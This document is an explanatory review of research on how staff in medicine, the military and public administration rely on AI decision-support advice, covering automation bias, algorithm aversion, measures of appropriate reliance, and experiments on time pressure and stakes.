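# Preparing Staff for High-Stakes Decisions Made with AI Advice

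## What readiness to decide with AI advice means

In medicine, the armed forces, emergency services and public administration, people increasingly make serious decisions after seeing a recommendation from an AI system. A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Some of these systems sort images or records into classes (tumour or no tumour, friendly or hostile). Others run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Some are already in use where mistakes kill. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on one called the Maven Smart System to bring targeting information to senior commanders in minutes, where the same work used to take hours or days, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

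The person who acts on AI advice usually holds decision authority, which is formal permission to make or approve a given kind of decision. The institution that grants it, such as a hospital, army or ministry, has to judge whether the person is ready. Readiness is the demonstrated ability to decide well with a particular AI system, on a particular task, under realistic conditions. Most of the research that helps explain what it means to decide well covers only the narrower question of when people follow advice.

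### One decision and its four outcomes

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, an aircraft identification task. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to record whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. A recommendation then appeared, in some rounds from an AI algorithm and in others from a human analyst, with a line on how much testing and training the adviser had had. The cadet saw the first answer again and either confirmed or changed it. A radiologist who reads a scan, looks at the software's marking and then signs the report follows much the same sequence, but with more time and a real patient.

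The researchers made some recommendations wrong on purpose. A seeded error is a wrong recommendation inserted to see whether the person catches it. They also had each cadet commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In an experiment, this lets researchers measure what the advice changed. In daily work, the same step can serve as a forcing function, which is any step that makes a person think before accepting advice.

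Whatever the task, the advice is either correct or incorrect and the person either follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct use | Under-reliance: the person loses the benefit of good advice |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Over-reliance: the person acts on the system's mistake | Correct rejection |

Reliance is a behavior, which researchers measure by whether a person follows the AI's advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

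### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help to achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. People may also follow advice from someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best choice available.

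A questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trust and belief followed the AI's recommendation more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement with the advice.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's reliability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also point out that trust can be too coarse. A person may judge a system about right on average but trust it equally on clear and obscured images, or trust all its functions to a degree that only one of them justifies. This is a good reason to tie readiness to a particular system and task.

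### Errors in both directions

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, often after false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, and it can promote both misuse and disuse. An error that an organisation blames on the operator's training may therefore stem from how the function was automated.

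Discussions of decisions made with AI advice now commonly use the terms automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on incorrect automated advice. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters complied, whereas only one quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, if no alert sounds, a pilot flying on autopilot may miss a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows.

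The table above does not include omission errors, because they occur when there is no advice to follow or reject. An experiment that shows people advice and records their response, as the West Point one did, cannot detect them. They may also need a different remedy, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake made with a machine's help as automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence against the system's cue. They would also exclude mistakes made under a workload so unreasonable that the operator could not check the system. On their view, those mistakes reflect bad working conditions rather than bias.

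Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice that should be followed. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

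Automation bias and algorithm aversion lead to errors on different cases, and one person can make both kinds, following wrong advice on an unfamiliar case and rejecting right advice on a case they think they know. A blanket warning to be sceptical will make people follow less advice of every kind, so they will make fewer commission errors but reject more good advice. Only an ability to tell good advice from bad reduces both errors, and an intervention can change how much advice people follow without changing that ability. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the effect on following advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect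 advice.

Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from West Point, that reducing one bias does not automatically reduce the other. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. The lesson is plausible, but the rejection rates are weak support for it, because "following" the advice meant switching to it, and someone whose first answer already matched the advice could not switch.

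The trial counts suggest that the analysis included cadets who already agreed with the advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so we would expect about 524 trials if agreements were included. The analysis covers 516. Roughly half of those would have carried correct advice. If so, counting all 229 recorded "rejections" as real would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times in ten. It is much more likely that many of them were right from the start and kept an answer that the advice confirmed.

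### The correct-switch and correct-hold rates

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by building their measures around the first answer. The person decides alone, sees the advice and decides again. First answer, advice and final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice agree, and the researchers set these aside, because an unchanged answer gives no clue whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The disagreements yield two rates:

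- The correct-switch rate is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and correct AI advice in which the person adopts the advice. The literature calls it relative AI reliance, or RAIR.
- The correct-hold rate is the share of cases with a correct first judgement and wrong AI advice in which the person keeps their judgement. The literature calls it relative self-reliance, or RSR.

Suppose a person works through 100 yes-or-no cases, and never abandons an answer that the AI shares.

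| First judgement and advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66 | Keeps the shared answer | 66 |
| AI alone right | 20 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Person alone right | 10 | Holds in 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 4 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 85 |

The correct-switch rate is 12/20, or 0.60, and the correct-hold rate is 7/10, or 0.70. Together, the person and the AI get 85 cases right. Alone, the person would have got 66 + 10 = 76 right, and the AI 66 + 20 = 86.

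If *s* is the correct-switch rate and *h* is the correct-hold rate, the final score is 66 + 20*s* + 10*h*. Someone who accepts all the AI's advice (*s* = 1, *h* = 0) scores 86, the same as the AI. Someone who always switches and holds correctly scores 96, because neither the person nor the AI has the right answer in the other four cases. A person who switches correctly in 12 of the 20 cases would tie with the AI by holding correctly in eight of the ten, and would need nine to beat it.

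Suppose a course on automation bias makes this person warier. They now hold in nine cases instead of seven, so their commission errors on the cases they had first judged correctly fall from three to one. A test made up entirely of seeded errors would show a clear improvement. But they also switch correctly in only eight cases instead of twelve, so their final score drops from 85 to 83.

A cruder score leaves out the first answer and measures how often the final answer matches correct advice and differs from incorrect advice. In the original example, those rates are 78 out of 86 (91 per cent) and 7 out of 14 (50 per cent). The 91 per cent overstates how well the person used the advice, because their first answer was already right in 66 of those 78 cases. The 50 per cent understates it, because in four of the seven failures the person had been wrong before seeing the advice.

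Whether 85 amounts to appropriate reliance depends on the definition. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), the literature has not defined the term well, but a common definition is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, in each case. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) prefer to define it as relying on the system in situations where it is more accurate than humans. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, a test that the person in the example fails by one case.

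That is a demanding standard, and a difference of one case in a hundred could easily be luck. It also counts every error equally, although missing a cancer and ordering a needless test are not equally bad. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could judge appropriateness on ethical grounds instead, since people have a duty of oversight in high-stakes decisions. But their test does raise the question of what the human adds, which depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. If its errors are random, with no pattern that a person could recognise, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average, and the person in the example should accept all the AI's advice and get 86 cases right. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are systematic, so that someone who knows the system can anticipate them.

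Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in 200 people recruited online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, participants switched correctly in 29.6 per cent of the relevant cases and held correctly in 71.9 per cent. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, correct switching rose to 38.9 per cent (p = 0.05), while correct holding, at 69.5 per cent, did not change significantly. Average trust was almost unchanged, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale. Because the participants were laypeople with a few cents at stake per answer, we can infer little about doctors or officers from these percentages. The experiment does show that one rate can change while the other rate and average trust stay about the same. Participants also failed to use most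 of the good advice they got, an error that people worried about automation bias tend to overlook, although caution was reasonable with advice this unreliable.

### What a ready person needs

The two rates describe how someone performed on a set of cases. An employer also wants to know what would let that person repeat the performance next month, and the literature offers less guidance on this. In the classic accounts, Parasuraman and Riley define the use of automation, and Lee and See define trust in it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three rival views of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments looked only at whether final decisions followed correct advice and departed from incorrect advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two asked whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Raees and Papangelis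 found no consensus on measures, did not define the readiness of staff, and noted that 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers.

"Demonstrated ability to decide well" is a working definition of readiness, not a settled one. Research on how people rely on AI suggests five components: skill at the task without AI, knowledge of the system's limits, confidence that matches one's ability, composure under load, and willingness both to overrule the system and to accept its advice. These components are inferred from that research and are not a validated scale.

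Skill comes first because people must form a correct judgement before they can hold on to it. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task rely more on AI, and more so as the task gets harder. But skill alone may not protect people from bad advice. Kahn and colleagues found that accuracy in the practice rounds did not predict who would follow incorrect AI advice, once they controlled for whether the person was a cadet.

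Official texts mention knowledge of the system's limits more readily than any other component of readiness. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do. The cadets made some use of this kind of knowledge, switching their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested. The comparison group from the public made almost no distinction between the two. But a label about testing describes the system as a whole. To know which advice to reject, a person must know which kinds of case the system gets wrong, and that is much harder to teach.

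Staff need an accurate sense of how reliable their own judgement is, because whenever they disagree with the AI they have to decide which answer to trust. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) concerns people who overestimate their own competence, which can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. Someone who believes they are right nine times in ten, but is right only seven, will dismiss advice that should have made them reconsider. An expert who underrates themselves will instead give up correct answers.

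Composure under load is the capacity to keep using the other abilities when time is short and the stakes are high. It is a separate ability because a person can show all the others in a quiet classroom without it, and because Jovchevski and colleagues list workload and time constraints among the factors that influence automation bias.

Knowing the evidence against a system's advice is easy to confuse with being willing to act on it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where operators never consult the evidence against a system's cue, from strong automation bias, where they see that evidence and defer to the system anyway. Better checking habits might cure the weak kind but don't help with the strong kind, because the operator already has the evidence. In the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile units engaged a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three aircrew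 died. The operators had noticed that the system was unreliable but still acted on its threat classification.

Accepting advice takes willingness too, since it means giving up an answer one has already committed to, perhaps in front of colleagues. In the 100-case example, an officer or doctor who never switches to the system's answer would be right in the ten cases where they alone were right, but wrong in the twenty where the AI alone was right. They would score 76, the same as without the system.

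## Three views of what makes staff ready

Suppose a hospital doctor approves an AI system's wrong recommendation even though the scan on the screen contradicts it. The hospital could send the doctor on a course, change how the software presents its advice, or cut the number of cases each doctor signs off in a shift. The choice depends on why the hospital thinks the doctor failed. Researchers offer three main explanations. The training view is that the doctor lacked a skill, the design view is that the software's design made the mistake more likely, and the conditions view is that the working conditions left the doctor no real chance to catch it. Few researchers hold only one of these views.

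### The training view

On the training view, judging AI advice is a skill that people build through education and practice. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, base their case for this view on how people come to trust a technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had already linked trust in AI to background knowledge of it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people who know nothing about a technology may fear and reject it, while people who know a little may overrate it. With more knowledge, trust should come to match what the system can do. If that is right, a short course could do harm by making wary beginners overconfident.

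West Point cadets in every subject practise working with AI tools as well as studying military technology. They also expect to use such tools in combat, which gives them a strong reason to learn where the tools fail.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so a better system may make the problem worse. They conclude that automation bias is "primarily a human factors and training issue". But human factors include screen layout and workflow, so this finding supports the design view as much as the training view.

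The training clause of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is based on similar reasoning. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the training is meant to help personnel make judgements suited to the context and become less prone to automation bias. This assumes that understanding changes behaviour. The cadet study cannot confirm that assumption, because it compared cadets with the public rather than with untrained cadets, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved causation.

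Supporters of training can reply to the design view that people have to understand a safeguard before it helps them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks to stop drivers from misusing its Autosteer function. The update came with no training, and drivers could ignore the written summary and even some of the safety features. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and a third narrowly avoided crashing. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

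The reply to the conditions view accepts part of it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to do better, because they control training, doctrine and operating rules together. A hospital that buys its software and borrows some of its staff controls much less. Still, staff who cannot tell good advice from bad will gain little from having time and authority.

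### The design view

Supporters of the design view doubt that people will act on what they know when they make a decision. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and reported that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was not a recommended use, so more information would hardly have helped him.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two explanations of automation bias. In the first, people save effort by relying on the system's cue instead of searching for evidence themselves, and they may do this without believing the system is superior. In the second, they trust the system too much because of its reputation or their own good experience with it. Either way, daily experience with a system that is usually right works against a warning given in a course.

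Their example is a loan officer who judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but without much confidence. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with that kind of income, which is the sort of thing a good course would teach. The officer defers to the system anyway because it has usually been right.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that when safety and regulatory reviewers routinely see AI output before forming their own judgement, the way they review changes gradually, and they find the change hard to notice. If so, it makes little sense to rely on reviewers to monitor themselves. Requiring them to record their own answer before seeing the AI's doesn't depend on their noticing the change.

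Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, meaning features that make a person think again before acting on advice. They discuss two tools. A reflection machine displays questions, such as why the system made this recommendation or what it might have overlooked. A defeater shows a reason to doubt the advice, such as a warning that the underlying data are unreliable or evidence for a different conclusion. If the system diagnoses condition A, a defeater might display the laboratory values that fit condition B better.

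Their case for friction is partly moral. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, so a person must exercise moral judgement over lethal force. Jovchevski and colleagues extend this to other grave decisions. They argue that the person in charge owes those affected a justification based on the facts of the case. A doctor who saw contrary evidence and deferred to the system anyway can say only that it is usually right. They consider such a doctor's error more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority, since the doctor was there to exercise judgement.

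They also argue that such deference can undermine a person's autonomy. A radiologist might see a lung nodule with spiky edges in a heavy smoker and judge it probably malignant, but discharge the patient because the system called it benign. The radiologist has then acted against their own belief. The argument is weaker if the radiologist was unsure, because they can then defer to a source they consider more reliable without contradicting themselves. It becomes stronger again if they keep giving up correct answers without coming to trust the system less.

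Neither argument shows that friction makes decisions more accurate, and a patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about how the doctor reached it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task they cannot check. Their case is therefore strongest when people can check the advice in a reasonable time.

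They consider several objections:

- Some decisions leave only seconds to act. Friction needs at least a little spare time, they concede, but it can come at an earlier stage, such as when a military team plans a mission.
- People may learn to click through the prompts. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the person actually wrote, though they worry that users and an LLM-based questioner could settle into superficial exchanges over time.
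- A reflection machine could have biases of its own. They consider the risk limited because it asks questions and does not supply facts. This is not fully convincing, since a question about one odd laboratory value also tells the doctor where to look.
- Too many defeaters could overload people or teach them to ignore all of them. Jovchevski and colleagues leave this problem open. It is a serious one: on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

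Supporters of the design view can best answer the training view with the case of the loan officer, who had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. They can answer the conditions view by pointing out that people show automation bias even when they have only one task, so a lighter workload would not be enough. A defeater might also give junior staff more standing to refuse, because they could cite the evidence it displayed.

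### The conditions view

A person can recognise that advice is poor and still follow it because rejecting it is too risky for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of a system called NarxCare may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count these cases as automation bias. Neither a course on automation bias nor a screen that asks the doctor to think again would address the cause.

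The same problem arises when people lack the time or information to check. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, observes that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. He gives the mild example of people reviewing bans on Gmail accounts. Green (2021) argues more broadly against policies that rely on human oversight to make government algorithms safe. He argues that such policies let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

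He would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the operator to the agency. Staff readiness would still matter, because the agency would have to measure how well its staff decide with the system to supply the evidence.

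Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a complex automated system fails. This protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a flight even when they have only partial control of the aircraft.

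Elish's argument concerns responsibility after an accident, but it also applies to readiness. A certificate that declares a person ready also gives the institution someone to blame. If that person has four minutes for a decision that needs twenty, the certificate protects the institution but not the patient. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes legal duties that would make it harder for institutions to protect themselves this way. Organisations that deploy AI would have to set up genuine collaboration between people and the system, developers would have to show that the system is robust, and both would have to monitor it and report failures.

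Researchers disagree about where the failure lay in the Israeli military's use of Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reports that analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target. They argue that if this left no time to check, the errors were wrongful use of the system. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and attribute the way the military used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. On both accounts, people above the analysts made the main decisions, so training or a better screen would have given the analysts only limited help.

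Supporters of the conditions view can reply to the training view that skill doesn't help staff who have no time to use it. They can reply to the design view that friction also takes time. When staff have no time to consider a prompt, they treat it as another box to tick, and the record that they ticked it makes them easier to blame.

### How to tell the views apart

The correct-switch and correct-hold rates make it possible to state what each view predicts.

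| View | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | With the same screen and workload, trained staff hold correctly more often than equally able colleagues, and switch correctly at least as often | Trained staff know more about the system but follow wrong advice as often, or they reject good and bad advice alike |
| Design | The same people hold correctly more often after the screen or procedure changes, with no extra teaching | The gain disappears as people get used to the change, or lost correct switches cancel it |
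| Conditions | The same person decides worse when cases pile up, evidence is hard to reach or overrides are risky | Performance stays steady across those changes, or people with ample time, evidence and authority follow wrong advice just as often |

These predictions can all be true at once. Someone who believes working conditions matter most can accept that a course helps in a quiet classroom. Researchers would have to vary both the training and the workload to find out whether the course still helps on a busy ward.

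### Where the views combine

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita place the causes of automation bias at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. They recommend that users meet qualification standards and requalify where necessary, that designers keep to a consistent philosophy and explain any departure from it to existing users, and that organisations review their policies as the technology changes.

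Their comparison of two American air-defence systems shows how the levels interact. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS have similar functions, and both can fire automatically or leave the decision to a person. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and operators learned to react quickly and trust it. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the decision to fire on a wrongly identified target.

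The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them in training that parts of the system could fail. Yet the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down the Iranian airliner. Teaching people to doubt a system does not ensure that they will read it correctly under stress.

The comparison is useful but cannot show which level matters most, because it covers only a few accidents in different wars and the organisations differed in training, rules and staffing all at once. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also exclude time pressure, workload and stress from their study, although they acknowledge that these factors, which supporters of the conditions view care about most, can make automation bias better or worse.

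### The disputed questions

The disagreement between the three views comes down to six questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Does pressure change how much people rely on AI? A heavy workload may lead them to accept advice unchecked. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research on algorithm aversion in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so a decision that is both rushed and grave could pull them in opposite directions.
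- Does training change what people do, or only what they know? The loan officer would have passed a written test on the system's limits.
- Does changing the display or the procedure work better than training? Friction has to help people reject bad advice without also putting them off good advice.
- Can an institution test readiness before it grants authority? Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita want standards for user understanding, but understanding a system is not the same as deciding well with it.
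- Do bad working conditions cancel out readiness? If they do, a licence should cover the workload and the right to refuse as well as the person.
- Does readiness last? Skills fade when a system does most of the work, and a software update can make what people learned about the old version wrong.

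## How time pressure, workload and high stakes change reliance on AI

The effect of pressure on reliance depends partly on the kind of pressure. Time pressure means having too little time for the decision. Workload is the amount of work competing for a person's attention, and it can be heavy even when nothing is urgent. Acute stress is the reaction of body and mind to a threat. Stakes are the harm a mistake could do to other people or to the person deciding. A judge with a month to consider a long prison sentence faces high stakes but little time pressure. A doctor treating a badly injured child in a crowded emergency department may face all four at once.

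Any of these could plausibly raise or lower reliance.

| Pressure | Why people might rely on AI more | Why people might rely on AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | They skip the checks and accept what is on the screen | They have no time to read the advice or reconsider their own answer |
| Workload | Other tasks take their attention, so they don't look for contrary evidence | They stop opening the tool or reading its alerts |
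| Acute stress | Anxious people look for guidance | Attention narrows to the apparent threat, so they miss data that don't fit it |
| High stakes | Following the system is easier to defend if things go wrong | They fear blame for trusting a machine, or check its advice more carefully |

Haste and stress may also make people hold on to their first interpretation. They will then rely on the AI more if that interpretation came from the AI, and less if they formed it themselves.

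Pressure can also make decisions worse without changing how often people follow advice. A hurried person may reject more good advice and accept more bad advice, which lowers both the correct-switch and correct-hold rates. The experiments below varied time or stakes, but none added competing tasks or put anyone in danger, so they provide little evidence about workload or acute stress.

### Pathologists against the clock

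Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually make the estimate quickly and by eye, and often disagree.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how a deadline affects this task. All 28 participants worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage in 20 images without help, then again after a two-week break with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on the rest.

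Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could measure how far each person moved towards the AI's figure. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent and the AI's figure is 40. A final estimate of 30 gives a weight of 0.5, because the pathologist has moved half the distance. But a final estimate of 50 gives 1.5, one of 10 gives −0.5, and the formula breaks down when the advice equals the initial estimate. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

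reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This rise is small, since someone whose first estimate was 20 points from the AI's figure would move only about one point further towards that figure with the countdown.

Some of the rise in the score may not reflect greater reliance on the AI. The adjusted formula ignores whether an estimate moves towards or away from the advice, so a pathologist who moves from 20 to 10 per cent when the AI advises 40 still scores 0.25. A pathologist who pays no attention to the AI but happens to judge the same image at 20 per cent and then, two weeks later, at 25 per cent gets the same score. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which would raise the score even if nobody relied more on the AI. Without AI, the average error rose from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points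 under the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also modelled how much weight people gave to each figure. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This points the same way but is not conclusive, because a noisier first estimate would also lose weight in such a model. The AI's help still lowered the average error, to 11.74 points without the countdown and 12.23 with it.

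Extra reliance is more worrying if it produces more mistakes. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports how often someone first put a sample on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it.

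The errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.79 points from the true figure instead of 19.42. But individual errors varied so widely that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test it for significance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that pressure made these errors larger. It gives no sign that pressure made them more frequent, though there were too few errors to rule out a modest increase.

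The 38 errors are about 7 per cent of all estimates made with AI. The failure rate among people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice must be higher, because the total includes many estimates where the AI was right or the person was wrong to begin with. The AI moved people to the correct side of the threshold in only 29 cases. So it reduced their average error but moved them to the wrong side of this threshold more often than to the right side.

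The same experiment also tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, expected that it would, partly because earlier research had found this effect in criminal investigators. Participants followed the AI more closely when its figure matched their own earlier mistake, but the countdown appeared to weaken this tendency.

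### Reasoning puzzles with a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found no comparable rise in reliance among laypeople using a chatbot. Participants were given seven reasoning puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer, and could choose to consult ChatGPT on any of them. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

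In the first study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People who could consult it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

In the second study, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

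| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved the puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

Under time pressure, people in Shaw and Nave's study opened the chat slightly less often and followed wrong advice about as often as before, although Shaw and Nave had expected reliance to increase. People followed correct advice less, but the difference between the two kinds of advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). Unfinished puzzles counted as wrong, so some people may have read the right answer but run out of time to enter it.

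Accuracy fell wherever there was a time limit, including by 14 points on the puzzle without a chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles, the share of puzzles solved despite wrong advice dropped from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent. This drop is easy to misread as growing deference to the chatbot, but a simpler explanation is that people reason worse in a hurry.

Participants followed wrong advice in three cases out of four, but the chatbot may not have caused all those errors. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it had probably already made the same mistake. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer before the advice, so the correct-switch and correct-hold rates cannot be calculated.

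### When mistakes cost more

In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice in 42.3 per cent of cases, against 20.0 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

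The study changed the reward and the feedback together, so it does not establish that higher stakes alone make people more careful with AI. Immediate feedback could also have made people more careful, because it shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. A doctor who discharges a patient may not learn for months, or ever, whether the decision was right. Even with both the reward and the feedback, people followed wrong advice in more than half the cases where they had asked for it.

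Results are less encouraging in experiments without this running feedback. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 crowdworkers sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, the same task Schemmer and colleagues used. Participants got feedback on only two practice reviews. In the ordinary condition they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. When they could also lose 80 cents for each wrong one, the correct-hold rate fell by 6 per cent among those who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict and by 8 per cent among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The fear of loss seems to have made them give up some correct answers.

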